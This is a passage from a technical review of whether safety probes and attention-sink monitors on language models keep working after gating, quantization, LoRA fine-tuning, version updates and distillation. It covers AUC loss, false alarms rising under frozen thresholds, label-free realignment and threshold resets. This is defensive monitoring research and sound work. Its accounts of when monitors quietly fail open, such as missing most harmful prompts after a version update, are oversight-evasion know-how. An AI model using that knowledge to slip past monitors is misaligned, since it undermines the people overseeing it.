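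Text length also affects sink measurements. In the small ungated models, the first token's share of attention fell from 31.6% at 96 tokens to 12.6% at 768 tokens, but rose from about 30 times to 97 times what it would be if every token had an equal share. If an operator set a threshold on raw sink scores using short texts, it would therefore be wrong for long ones, even if the model had not changed.

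### Spikes before full attention

Understanding the hybrid result requires examining how massive activations form when most layers have no softmax. In a hybrid model, only the full-attention layers can attend directly to every earlier token, and only they can have attention sinks.

Su and colleagues recorded the main sink token's largest activation at each layer. In models with few full-attention layers, this value rose sharply just before each of them and dropped again afterwards. They call this a pre-attention spike. In one model with 1.3 billion parameters, they traced a single coordinate and found that layer 11 wrote a large value into it. In layer 12, which uses full attention, later tokens put a disproportionate share of their attention on the sink token. Layer 12 then added a value of the opposite sign, which cancelled most of the spike.

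When full-attention layers are closer together, the cancellation is less complete and the large values persist from one full-attention layer to the next. In the same family of models, the activation level between two spikes was 18% of the smaller spike when one layer in twelve used full attention, and 78% when one in three did. In an ordinary transformer, where every layer uses full attention, massive activations last through most of the network.

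To show that the spike follows the attention layer and not a particular depth, the researchers trained 24-layer models of 340 million parameters, each with a single full-attention layer at layer 4, 12 or 20. The spike always formed directly before that layer. It was weak when the attention layer was at layer 4 and strongest when it was at layer 20.

Adding output gates to the full-attention layers made the spikes much smaller, but a small peak remained in the same place and became more visible as training went on. Removing the linear layers' existing gates made the spikes moderately larger. This controlled test covers only the 340-million-parameter models.

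The same pattern occurs in Qwen3.5, where every fourth layer uses gated full attention. Su and colleagues examined versions with 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters. Between 90% and 99% of the sink token's peaks came directly before a full-attention layer. But each block has only three linear layers where a peak could occur, and ordinary tokens peaked in the same place 66% to 87% of the time, so the size of the activations is better evidence. Between spikes, the sink token's largest activation averaged 14 to 24, while that of ordinary tokens averaged 2 to 6.

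An average of 24 is far below 100, the usual threshold for a massive activation, which mostly resolves the disagreement with the earlier work. Qiu and colleagues measured the size of the activations and found that gates nearly removed the extreme ones, while Su and colleagues looked at their locations and found the same pattern, with smaller values. Qwen3.5 has no matching ungated version, so we can't tell how much of its reduction comes from the gates.

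Hybrid models may still rely on the remaining spikes. In six ungated hybrid models, Su and colleagues set the first token's four largest coordinates to zero before every full-attention layer. Average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. They also tried zeroing four random coordinates in two of the models, and accuracy stayed close to normal. Future hybrids will probably keep some version of these spikes.

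### Why the best layer for a probe may move

Developers usually choose the layer for a linear probe by testing several and keeping the best. In a hybrid model, the best layer may depend on where the full-attention layers are.

One reason is that a spike at the first token, like any massive activation, shifts the score of a probe that averages over the whole prompt. In a hybrid, this shift is largest if the probe reads the layer just before full attention, and it mostly disappears one layer later, once the spike has been cancelled.

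The second reason would apply even to a probe that reads only the last token. Linear layers can lose details of the earlier text, and a full-attention layer can recover them. In the 340-million-parameter models with a single full-attention layer, perplexity hardly depended on where that layer was. But accuracy at retrieving stated facts from documents was 8.0% with full attention at layer 4, 60.4% at layer 12 and 53.7% at layer 20. A probe on the last token can detect a detail only after some layer has brought it there. If a harmful instruction appears early in a long document, the probe may work best just after a full-attention layer and poorly just before it.

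If a successor has full attention in every sixth layer instead of every fourth, the layer number chosen for the old model may no longer be a good choice, even for a newly trained probe. This is a prediction from the retrieval results, since Su and colleagues did not train any monitors. Testing it by training a probe at every layer of the new model takes little compute.

### From matched models to monitors

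None of these groups ran a safety monitor on their models. The closest test is in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, which trained linear probes at each layer to predict the next token. Once training had converged, the probes did about equally well on the gated and ungated models, and excluding the first token made little difference. This suggests that gating does not make the residual stream harder to read with a linear classifier. The result is weaker evidence about a signal such as deception, because training rewards the model for keeping information about the next token.

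Qiu and colleagues also provide some evidence on what enters the residual stream. They found that the average size of a head's output was 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it, which was close to the output of an ungated model. A monitor that reads attention outputs should therefore take its values after the gate.

Outputs of similar size can still differ in content. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* compared the patterns that outputs form across the tokens of a text, after rescaling every coordinate to the same variance. The gate preserved 74% of the variance in patterns that matched the sinks and 94.5% in those that did not. Standardizing a probe's inputs would not undo this difference, because the outputs had already been rescaled before the comparison. When the gate used one value per token instead of one per coordinate, the figures were 95.7% and 99.0%, so gates that differ between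 coordinates seem to change the outputs more.

A fall in average sink attention does not show whether a sink-based detector has lost its signal. Suppose a head puts 50% of its attention on the first token for correct answers and 44% for false ones, and the detector flags anything below 47%. If a redesign divides both figures by ten, along with the variation around them, a detector that keeps its 47% threshold will flag every answer, but lowering the threshold to 4.7% will restore its old accuracy. If the redesign instead leaves 5% in both cases, no threshold will help. The drop in average sink attention from 46.7% to 4.8% is consistent with both outcomes, and only labelled answers from the gated model could show which one occurred.

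These pairs are also a poor test of frozen residual-stream probes, which would probably fail on a separately trained model even if the gate did no harm. A fairer comparison would add gates to a finished model and train it a little further, as *Heads of Security* did with gpt-oss, because the residual stream's coordinates would stay closer to their old meaning.

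## Unchanged probes after quantization, fine-tuning and version updates

Most updates are much smaller changes than pretraining a new model with a new attention mechanism. Developers round the weights, fine-tune the model, or replace it with the next release in the same family, and the coordinates of the residual stream may keep much of their old meaning. Duan froze probes through such updates and found that fine-tuning often damages their ability to rank examples. Shire and Kim also froze the alarm threshold, and found that the ranking barely changed but false alarms rose as much as fifteenfold.

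### Twelve updates to two models

Duan trained linear probes on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, for four monitoring tasks. The harmfulness probe flags harmful prompts, and the privacy probe flags prompts that contain personal information. The refusal probe separates unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe. The high-stakes probe separates high-stakes from low-stakes versions of the same synthetic prompts. Each task had up to 1,000 examples, with 30% held out for testing. Duan trained the probes at six layers, using five random subsamples of the training examples at each layer.

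Five of the twelve updates were quantization methods: general-purpose 8-bit and 4-bit formats, GPTQ, AWQ, and a SmoothQuant-style 8-bit method. Three were LoRA adapters trained to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests, or remove personal information from text. Three more were the same adapters merged into the model's weights. The last was a safety adapter trained with QLoRA, which fine-tunes a model whose base weights are stored in 4 bits.

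Two models, four tasks, twelve updates, six layers and five subsamples make 2,880 combinations, which Duan calls cells. Duan completed 2,520 of them but not the other 360, because those needed quantized versions of Gemma that nobody had published.

Duan set the criteria for damage before the full run. A big drop is a fall in AUC of at least 0.05, and an operational failure is an AUC below 0.70 after the update. Only probes with an AUC of at least 0.75 before the update counted, so every operational failure is also a big drop. All the probes met this threshold.

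| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General 8-bit and 4-bit formats | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| SmoothQuant-style 8-bit | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Across all the quantization methods, 16 of 840 cells (1.9%) had a big drop. When Duan varied the cutoff for a big drop from 0.03 to 0.07, the share of cells with one stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. None of the five quantization methods rotates the residual stream, so the result does not extend to methods that do, such as QuaRot and SpinQuant.

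Merging an adapter made almost no difference. In only 3 of 720 pairs was there a big drop in one version, merged or unmerged, but not the other. The damage therefore comes from the change in weights, so a developer can't avoid it by serving the adapter separately.

The evidence that QLoRA is worse than LoRA is weaker than the table suggests, because the QLoRA row covers only a safety adapter, while the LoRA row averages three adapters with different purposes. Bakker and Louizos also found that safety fine-tuning harms unchanged probes far more than quantization does, but in their tests on Qwen2.5 7B, QLoRA harmed them less than ordinary LoRA did.

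The 2,520 cells also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because they all come from two models and four datasets, and the five probes at a given layer share most of their training examples. This matters little for the gap between quantization and fine-tuning, which is large and appears in both models, but a difference of a few percentage points could easily disappear if a third model were added.

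### Privacy probes fail most often

Results varied almost as much across the four tasks as across the updates. The detection column shows the median change in the share of positive examples caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Probe | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Change in detection (points) | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
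| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 | 7.9% | 0% |

These rates combine quantization with fine-tuning, so they understate the harm from fine-tuning. Each task had 210 quantization cells and 420 fine-tuning cells. The privacy probes had 360 large drops, of which at most 16 can come from quantization, so at least 82% of the fine-tuning cells had a large drop. For the refusal probes, the share was at most 12%.

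Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow, surface-level feature, which fine-tuning may displace more easily than a broad concept such as harmfulness. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the model on text containing personal information. The privacy probes' low starting point also explains part of their operational failures. A typical privacy probe had to lose only 0.15 to fall below 0.70, whereas a typical refusal probe could lose 0.29. The low starting point doesn't explain the privacy probes' big drops, which are defined by the change rather than the final level.

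The refusal probes held up even when fine-tuning trained the model to refuse. Changing a behaviour therefore doesn't necessarily break the monitor for it.

The high-stakes probes lost only 0.014 of AUC, but the share of positive examples they caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. The 11.7-point drop is imprecise because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, and 1% of those is one or two prompts. It also applies only if someone adjusts the threshold to keep the false-positive rate at 1%, so it doesn't show how the probes would perform with an unchanged threshold.

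### The signal usually moves

A frozen probe can fail because the update erased the signal or because the signal now lies in a different direction. A developer can tell which happened by training a new probe on the updated model's activations. If the signal is gone, the new probe will fail too.

Duan trained new probes on the updated models for 42 cells, and they recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. The classes were about as separable in the updated models' activations as before, but the old probes were using the wrong direction. Shire and Kim got a similar result with other models, where retraining the probes changed AUC by a median of less than 0.01, so there was little separation to recover.

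*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested frozen probes on small models during continued training and found that they fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. A linear map fitted without labels restored them in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance, and the rest required a map that also stretches or skews the activations along roughly 16 to 64 directions. Rotating a probe's weights is therefore only a partial fix after further training, although it exactly repairs the damage from QuaRot.

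Further training can also remove the signal a probe reads. Dingeto trained a 160-million-parameter model with an extra objective that made the presence of certain words easy to read from its activations. New probes then had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. After 250 steps of ordinary training without that objective, even newly trained probes reached only 0.83 to 0.85, and after 2,000 steps they scored close to probes on a comparison model never trained with it. The safety signals Duan studied survived fine-tuning, but perhaps only because the models still used them.

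### Realigning activations without labels

Retraining requires labelled examples from the updated model. Duan's alternative, label-free realignment, keeps the old probe unchanged and maps the new activations back into the old coordinates. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model, records the activations in pairs, and fits a matrix A that maps each new activation as closely as possible to its old counterpart. The monitor then multiplies every new activation by A before applying the probe.

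Suppose two prompts had the activations (3, 1) and (−1, 2) in the old model and have (1, 6) and (2, −2) in the new one. The update swapped the two coordinates and doubled the one that used to be first. A matrix can undo this by halving the second coordinate and then swapping the two back. If a later prompt has the activation (0.5, 4) in the new model, the matrix turns it into (2, 0.5). A probe that reads only the first coordinate then gives a score of 2, instead of the 0.5 it would give without the matrix. The developer can fit the matrix without knowing which prompts are harmful. In a real model with thousands of coordinates, the fit needs many prompts and is never exact.

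One matrix per layer works for all the monitors on that layer, because the matrix describes how the model changed and doesn't depend on what each probe detects.

Of the 216 cells Duan tested, 105 needed no repair. Realignment repaired the other 111: 51 for privacy, 27 for harmfulness, 24 for high stakes and 9 for refusal. A random rotation, or a matrix fitted on wrongly paired prompts, made the probes much worse, so the improvement depends on pairing each prompt with itself.

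A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. This standard was lenient, but most repairs far exceeded it. The privacy probes returned to an AUC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and the harmfulness probes also recovered almost completely.

### Predicting which probes to check first

A developer with dozens of probes may not have time to retest all of them after every update. Duan trained models to predict how much AUC each probe would lose, based on information available before testing the updated model, including the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and how far apart the classes were in the original activations.

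The baseline was a lookup table of average losses for similar cells. Duan compared the predictor with this baseline by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of losses matches the real one and 0 if they are unrelated. When the predictor had never seen the family of updates, its correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best lookup table. For a monitoring task it had never seen, the figures were 0.67 and 0.62. For a new model they were 0.67 and 0.64, which fell short of the 0.05 margin Duan had set in advance.

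If a developer has time to retest only 30% of the cells, choosing them by the predictor's risk estimates finds up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives did. But the advantage was smallest for a new model, where a developer would have the least experience to go on. The study included only two models, so for this test the predictor was trained on one and applied to the other.

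### How a uniform shift multiplies false alarms

Shifting all the scores by the same amount doesn't change the AUC, but it can multiply the false alarms at a strict threshold. Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 on harmless prompts and 3 on harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 on both. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts and 75% of the harmful ones, and the AUC is 0.98.

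Now suppose an update adds 1 to every score. The AUC is still 0.98, but the threshold is 1.33 standard deviations above the new harmless mean, and 9.2% of harmless prompts exceed it. If a service handles a million harmless prompts a day, false alarms rise from 10,000 to 92,000. The detection rate also rises, to 95%, so a developer who tested only on harmful prompts would conclude that the monitor had improved.

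An update that subtracts 1 from every score instead cuts false alarms to 0.04% and detection to 37%. Operators would see fewer alarms and might welcome the change.

Varshney had shown this effect in simulated data. Shire and Kim measured how often it happens when developers release new versions of real models.

### Sixteen public updates with a frozen threshold

Shire and Kim trained a probe for harmful prompts on each original model and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then applied the probe and threshold, unchanged, to the updated model. They studied 16 updates of open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Six turned a base model, trained only to predict text, into an instruction-tuned one, and a seventh replaced the base model Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B. They chose the other nine by a rule fixed in advance, eight of which updated models that already had some instruction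 tuning. They tested two of the 16 updates on two datasets and the rest on one, giving 18 combinations of update and dataset.

They count a monitor as failing closed if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and as failing open if the rate falls by half or more. Ten of the 18 cells failed closed and one failed open. The largest AUC change was 0.0058, and by Duan's criteria no cell was damaged.

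| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B: base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B: base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B: base to first fine-tuning stage | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
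| Qwen2.5 7B: base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B: first to second fine-tuning stage | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct: v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiple of 17.4 is slightly higher than the ratio of these two rates because it is an average over 1,000 ways of splitting the harmless prompts into a set for choosing the threshold and a set for testing it.

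The last row is the most worrying for safety because the monitor missed almost two thirds of harmful prompts after a routine version update, and the AUC didn't reflect this. This is one of 18 cases, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

Nine of the ten cells that started from a base model failed closed, compared with one of the eight that started from an instruction-tuned model. Shire and Kim decline to attribute this difference to the type of update because the prompt format also differed. In most of the base-model tests, the instruction-tuned successor received raw text without the chat formatting it was trained on. In the OLMo test, the format changed along with the weights.

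An overall false-positive rate can also mask a large increase on safe prompts that sound dangerous. After the update from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe flagged 2.2 times as many of these prompts, while its false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts rose by only 17%. At a middle layer of the Mistral base model, the share of safe but dangerous-sounding prompts flagged rose from 5.3% to 48.0% after instruction tuning.

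Replacing AUC or the linear probe didn't help. Between the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 base models, a standard measure of similarity between activations never fell below 0.993 out of 1, yet false positives tripled. When Shire and Kim replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, it still failed closed in seven of the nine cells where they tried it, compared with eight for the linear probe. A looser threshold reduced the factor by which false positives rose, as the bell-curve example predicts. In that example, the same shift multiplies a 1% false-positive rate by 9.2 but a 5% rate by only 5.2. For the Mistral update in the first row, the factor fell from 17.4 to 5.2 at a 5% target, but the probe still flagged about a quarter of harmless prompts.

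### Small amounts of safety training can be enough

The public updates differ in many ways, so Shire and Kim also ran a controlled test. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B with LoRA on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and on safety data. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate reached 1.6 times its target after 25 steps on Alpaca. After 25 steps on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, which used only about 400 examples, it reached 21 times the target.

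More training didn't make things worse. After 100 steps on the safety data, the multiple had fallen to 10.5, contrary to the prediction the researchers had recorded beforehand. A developer therefore can't assume that a brief fine-tuning run won't harm the monitor. Each dataset had only one training run, so the exact numbers could vary.

Safety training seems to do more damage because it moves harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side. The average shift was almost at right angles to the probe's direction, with a cosine of about 0.04, compared with an average of about 0.01 for random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space. Because the shift was long, this small component was enough to move many prompts over the threshold.

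### Why the studies disagree about AUC

In Duan's benchmark, LoRA lowered the AUC by a median of 0.037. In Shire and Kim's nine LoRA runs, the median fall was about 0.009, and they say they can't explain the difference. The studies used different models, data and tasks, and Shire and Kim also trained each probe on 3,200 examples, several times as many as Duan used.

Another possible explanation is the choice of tokens. Duan's probes read only the last token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens. The model prepares its answer at the last token, so fine-tuning may change the activations there more than at other tokens. When Shire and Kim repeated nine tests using only the last token, the AUC change for the OLMo base-model update went from a gain of 0.003 to a loss of 0.048. The repeat also used a different layer, so this evidence is only suggestive.

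Two probes trained for the same task also failed in opposite directions, depending on which tokens they used. After the update from Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the probe that averaged over tokens produced more than twice as many false positives, and the probe on the last position produced half as many.

### Two numbers explain most of the change

Shire and Kim asked whether a simple description of the scores could account for the new false-positive rate. Their two-moment model uses only the mean and standard deviation of the scores on harmless prompts, μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. It converts each old score into a predicted new one:

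new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

The predicted false-positive rate is the share of these scores at or above the old threshold.

In the bell-curve example, moving the mean from 0 to 1 raised the rate from 1% to 9.2%. If the standard deviation also grows from 1 to 1.3, the rate reaches 15.4%. If only the standard deviation grows, the rate is 3.7%. The spread affects the rate because a strict threshold lies far out in the tail, where a slightly wider curve contains many more prompts.

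Shire and Kim examined seven layers for each of the nine updates chosen in advance. The model's prediction was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 90.5% of these 63 cases. Most cases were easy to predict because they had barely moved. Of the 22 that had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the model was right for 17, while a version that included only the shift in the mean was right for 9.

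The model can explain a change only after the fact, because it needs the mean and spread of the probe's scores on the same prompts whose false-positive rate it predicts. But its success shows that the damage is mostly a change in the scale of those scores.

### Checking the false-positive rate without labels

The same two numbers give a check that a developer can run after each update. The developer keeps the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold T and scores them again with the updated model. The check then estimates how much the false-positive rate has changed, assuming that the scores follow a bell curve:

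G = P(Z > (T − μ₁)/σ₁) / P(Z > (T − μ₀)/σ₀)

Here Z is a standard normal variable, and the check raises an alert if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example with a larger mean and spread, G is about 15. The check needs no new labels because the prompts are already known to be harmless.

Shire and Kim tested the check on 156 combinations of update and layer, all starting from base models. They counted a combination as damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

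| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Duan's AUC criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate G | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of flagged stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUC criteria miss nearly all of the damage because they were designed to detect a different kind. The general test, by contrast, flags almost half of the harmless updates.

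Counting how many stored prompts exceed the threshold worked about as well as the formula, so a developer with 1,000 prompts has little reason to use the formula, which assumes a bell curve. The formula should be more useful with only 200 prompts, because a 1% rate would then depend on two of them, while the mean and standard deviation use all 200.

Neither check uses harmful prompts, so both can miss an update that stops the monitor from detecting one type of harm. In tests with updates built to have this effect, a small set of labelled harmful prompts from each category revealed every such loss at the larger of the two strengths tested. However, Shire and Kim designed this safeguard after seeing the results.

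### Resetting the threshold

If the false-positive rate has changed, the simplest fix is to choose a new threshold using the same stored prompts. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a target of 1%, the developer sorts the updated model's scores and sets T at the tenth highest. In the nine cells that Shire and Kim tested, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target.

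Those averages are over many random splits of the data, but in a single reset with 1,000 prompts, the true rate typically differs from 1% by about 0.3 percentage points. The stored prompts must also resemble the harmless traffic for which the developer set the original threshold. Anyone who can tamper with the stored prompts can make the reset threshold unsafe.

Resetting the threshold controls the number of false alarms but doesn't necessarily restore detection. After the Mistral update in the table, the probe caught 79.1% of harmful prompts at the old threshold and flagged 15% of harmless ones. At the new threshold it caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update. In most of the table's other cells, detection returned to about its old level or higher.

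Two repairs that use live traffic were less reliable. One sets the new threshold to flag the same share of current traffic as the old threshold flagged in recent traffic, for example 1.5%. This worked while the share of harmful prompts stayed at 1%. When it rose to 5%, harmful prompts accounted for most of the alarms this allowed, so the threshold went up and detection fell to between 21% and 32%.

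The other repair recomputes the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate, as described earlier for standardized probes. Recomputing them from a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts gave a false-positive rate of 1.0 to 1.7 times the target. Recomputing them from ordinary traffic, which is almost entirely harmless, gave a rate of 4.7 to 24 times the target and was worse than doing nothing in eight of nine cells.

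### What realignment leaves unrepaired

Duan judged realignment by AUC, which can't show whether the old threshold still fits. Shire and Kim therefore repeated the realignment with the threshold frozen. Duan's paper doesn't specify how to fit the matrix, so they tried both a least-squares fit, which can stretch and skew the activations, and a fit restricted to rotation around the mean.

The least-squares fit and the rotation both kept the AUC within Duan's limits in all 27 cases (18 main cells and nine LoRA runs). But the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases after the least-squares fit, and in 13 after the rotation.

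The unrepaired probe moved by more than that factor in only three of the nine updates chosen in advance. The least-squares fit missed the target in all nine, so it probably made the probe worse in at least six.

Least-squares fitting may be the reason. When the fit can't determine an old activation exactly, it predicts something closer to the average, which pulls extreme scores towards the middle. In the bell-curve example, shrinking the spread of harmless scores by 20% would lower the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.2% without changing the order of the prompts. Shire and Kim fitted these matrices on only 1,000 harmless prompts, fewer than the number of coordinates in the models, which would make the problem worse. Their results don't settle whether this is the cause, since one of their advance predictions about shrinkage failed.

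These results are consistent with Duan's 111 repairs. Duan started with probes that had lost their ranking, whereas Shire and Kim's probes had lost almost none of theirs, so there was almost nothing for realignment to restore. The results also show that a restored AUC doesn't justify keeping the old threshold. A developer who realigns a damaged probe should then reset the threshold on harmless prompts, which works however the realignment has distorted the scores.

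### Models and updates outside the tests

The models in both studies have between 2 and 9 billion parameters. The tests cover at most five probe tasks, and none of them is deception or sabotage by an agent. Nearly all the probes read the user's prompt. In twelve cells, Duan also tested probes that read the model's response, and their AUC fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 for the matching prompt probes. If that holds more widely, monitors of a model's behaviour need more attention after an update than filters on its input do.

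All the updates keep ordinary softmax attention and the same number of layers and coordinates. The largest architectural change came in the update from Mistral Instruct v0.1 to v0.2, which changed how the model encodes token positions and removed a limit on how far back each token could attend. In the main tests, which averaged over tokens, the monitor failed open only after this update. Because the weights changed at the same time, the experiment can't show whether they or the attention changes caused the failure. A developer could test this by changing only the attention settings and scoring the stored prompts again before any further training.

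## Probes carried to distilled models and to other model families

When a developer replaces a model outright, the value of keeping the old monitors depends mainly on whether the two models share a pretrained base. If they do, a frozen probe for harmful requests usually ranks prompts about as well as before, even after heavy distillation. On a model from another family, the same probe may do no better than guessing until someone maps between the two models' activation spaces.

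### Distillation and instruction tuning on the same base

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to two models derived from each. One was the developer's own instruction-tuned model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model, R1.

The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones, such as how to kill a Python process, that use similar alarming words. Each test used types of prompt that were not in the probe's training data. A safety direction is the average activation on unsafe prompts minus the average on safe ones, and the rotation columns give the angle between the old and new directions.

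| Base model | AUC on base | Change, distilled | Change, instruct | Rotation, distilled | Rotation, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | −0.006 | 34.9° | 33.6° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | +0.017 | 35.1° | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | +0.027 | 31.2° | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | +0.006 | 30.5° | 17.1° |

The error margins include a drop in AUC of up to about 0.045, so the results rule out a large drop but not a modest one. On 1,974 prompts from a separate benchmark, OR-Bench, the change in AUC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

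The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. Distillation also did not specifically target the safety signal, since it rotated 38 other directions by similar amounts. Tsatsos built these from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". In a preliminary run, models trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone had hardly moved, and the probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002.

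### Why the old probe can still read a rotated signal

A linear probe measures how far an activation lies along its weight vector and ignores movement at right angles to it. Suppose the average unsafe prompt lies 2 within-class standard deviations from the average safe one. If distillation turns the line between the averages by 30 degrees, the distance along the old direction is still 2 × cos 30°, or 1.73. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUC falls only from 0.92 to 0.89. A 90-degree turn would leave no separation along the old direction, and a random rotation in thousands of dimensions, such as QuaRot's, turns the line by nearly that much.

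On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. The probe's weights do not point exactly along the line between the averages, so part of the rotation can be at right angles to the weights, which doesn't change the scores. Some of the difference could also be chance, since there are only four model families.

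The successors were also easier to classify. A new probe on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 14B had an AUC of 0.951, compared with 0.899 for the original probe on the base model. Without retraining, the original probe scored 0.926 on the instruction-tuned model, about half of that improvement. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found the same tendency in OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Post-training lowered the error of truth probes at both 7 and 32 billion parameters, regardless of how many labels the probes were trained on.

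Probe directions seem to rotate mostly early in post-training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared the directions of probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, at several stages of Olmo training. The cosine similarity between the base model's direction and those of the later versions was 0.72 (44 degrees) for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 (34 degrees) for the 32-billion-parameter model. Among the three post-trained versions, it was at least 0.998 (less than 4 degrees). Shire and Kim's false-positive rates for OLMo 2 also changed a lot in the first stage of fine-tuning and very little in the second. Developers may therefore avoid most of this change by training a probe on the first fine-tuned checkpoint instead of the base model.

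### What the probes detect besides harm

A probe that survives an update is useful only if it detects something a simple text filter would miss. On XSTest, the best classifier using only the prompt's text had an AUC of 0.728, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the base-model probes. On OR-Bench, the gap was smaller: the text classifier had an AUC of 0.640 and the probes had 0.669 to 0.840, with the Llama 3.1 8B probe ahead by only 0.03.

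At their default threshold, the base-model probes flagged 59% to 81% of toxic OR-Bench prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound alarming. On the distilled models, the same probes with the same threshold flagged 38% to 68% of these harmless prompts. The AUC hardly changed, so the increase looks like the shift in scores that Shire and Kim measured after other updates.

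A threshold chosen on one set of prompts did not carry over to another, even when the model stayed the same. Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

### Why LoRA updates looked worse

Duan found much larger losses of AUC after small LoRA updates than Tsatsos found after distillation, which is surprising because distillation changes a model more. The choice of task explains part of the difference. Duan's refusal probes, the closest match to Tsatsos's, lost a median of only 0.005 AUC, and the largest losses were in privacy probes, which Tsatsos did not test.

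The token position may matter too, because Duan's probes used only the last token, while Tsatsos's did not. Tsatsos also left out the chat formatting. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared six base models, including OLMo 3 and Apertus, with their post-trained versions. Probes trained on the base models transferred well to the post-trained versions within the text, but less well at the position where the model gives its answer.

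The studies also started from different kinds of models. Duan further trained instruction-tuned models on narrow tasks. Tsatsos started from base models, so the frozen probes benefited from the clearer separation that general post-training produces.

### Students with a different architecture

All the distilled models in these tests keep the base model's architecture and tokenizer. Carrying a probe over to a student with a different architecture is harder. A search of preprints found no test of a safety probe on such a student, or on a language model whose softmax attention layers had been converted to linear attention.

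Linear attention replaces the softmax with a function φ that turns each query and key into a list of non-negative features:

output = φ(Q)(φ(K)ᵀV)

The part in the second bracket does not depend on the query, so a model can keep it as a running sum while generating text, without computing the full table of attention weights. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) describes a two-stage conversion. The first stage trains φ until linear attention approximates the softmax attention it replaces. The second initializes Mamba, a recurrent architecture without softmax attention, from the result and continues training.

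Whether a frozen probe would survive such a conversion probably depends on what the student takes from the teacher. If the student copies the teacher's embeddings and feed-forward layers, and each new layer learns to imitate the output of the one it replaces, the coordinates of the residual stream are more likely to keep their meaning. If the student starts from random weights and learns only from the teacher's text, nothing ties its coordinates to the teacher's, even if the two models give closely matching answers. A detector such as SinkProbe would lose its input in both cases.

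The closest experiment is in computer vision. *DiD It in 87 Minutes* (2026) converts an object detector's image encoder from softmax to linear attention and keeps the detector's later modules frozen. The encoder starts from all the compatible original weights and trains on unlabelled images. The frozen modules, much like a frozen probe, have to work with the output of a changed network. The paper warns that weights trained with softmax may not preserve the original behaviour once the attention changes. It would be simple to run a similar test on a language model by converting its attention layers, keeping the probe and its threshold, and scoring a stored set of prompts.

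### Why coordinates differ between families

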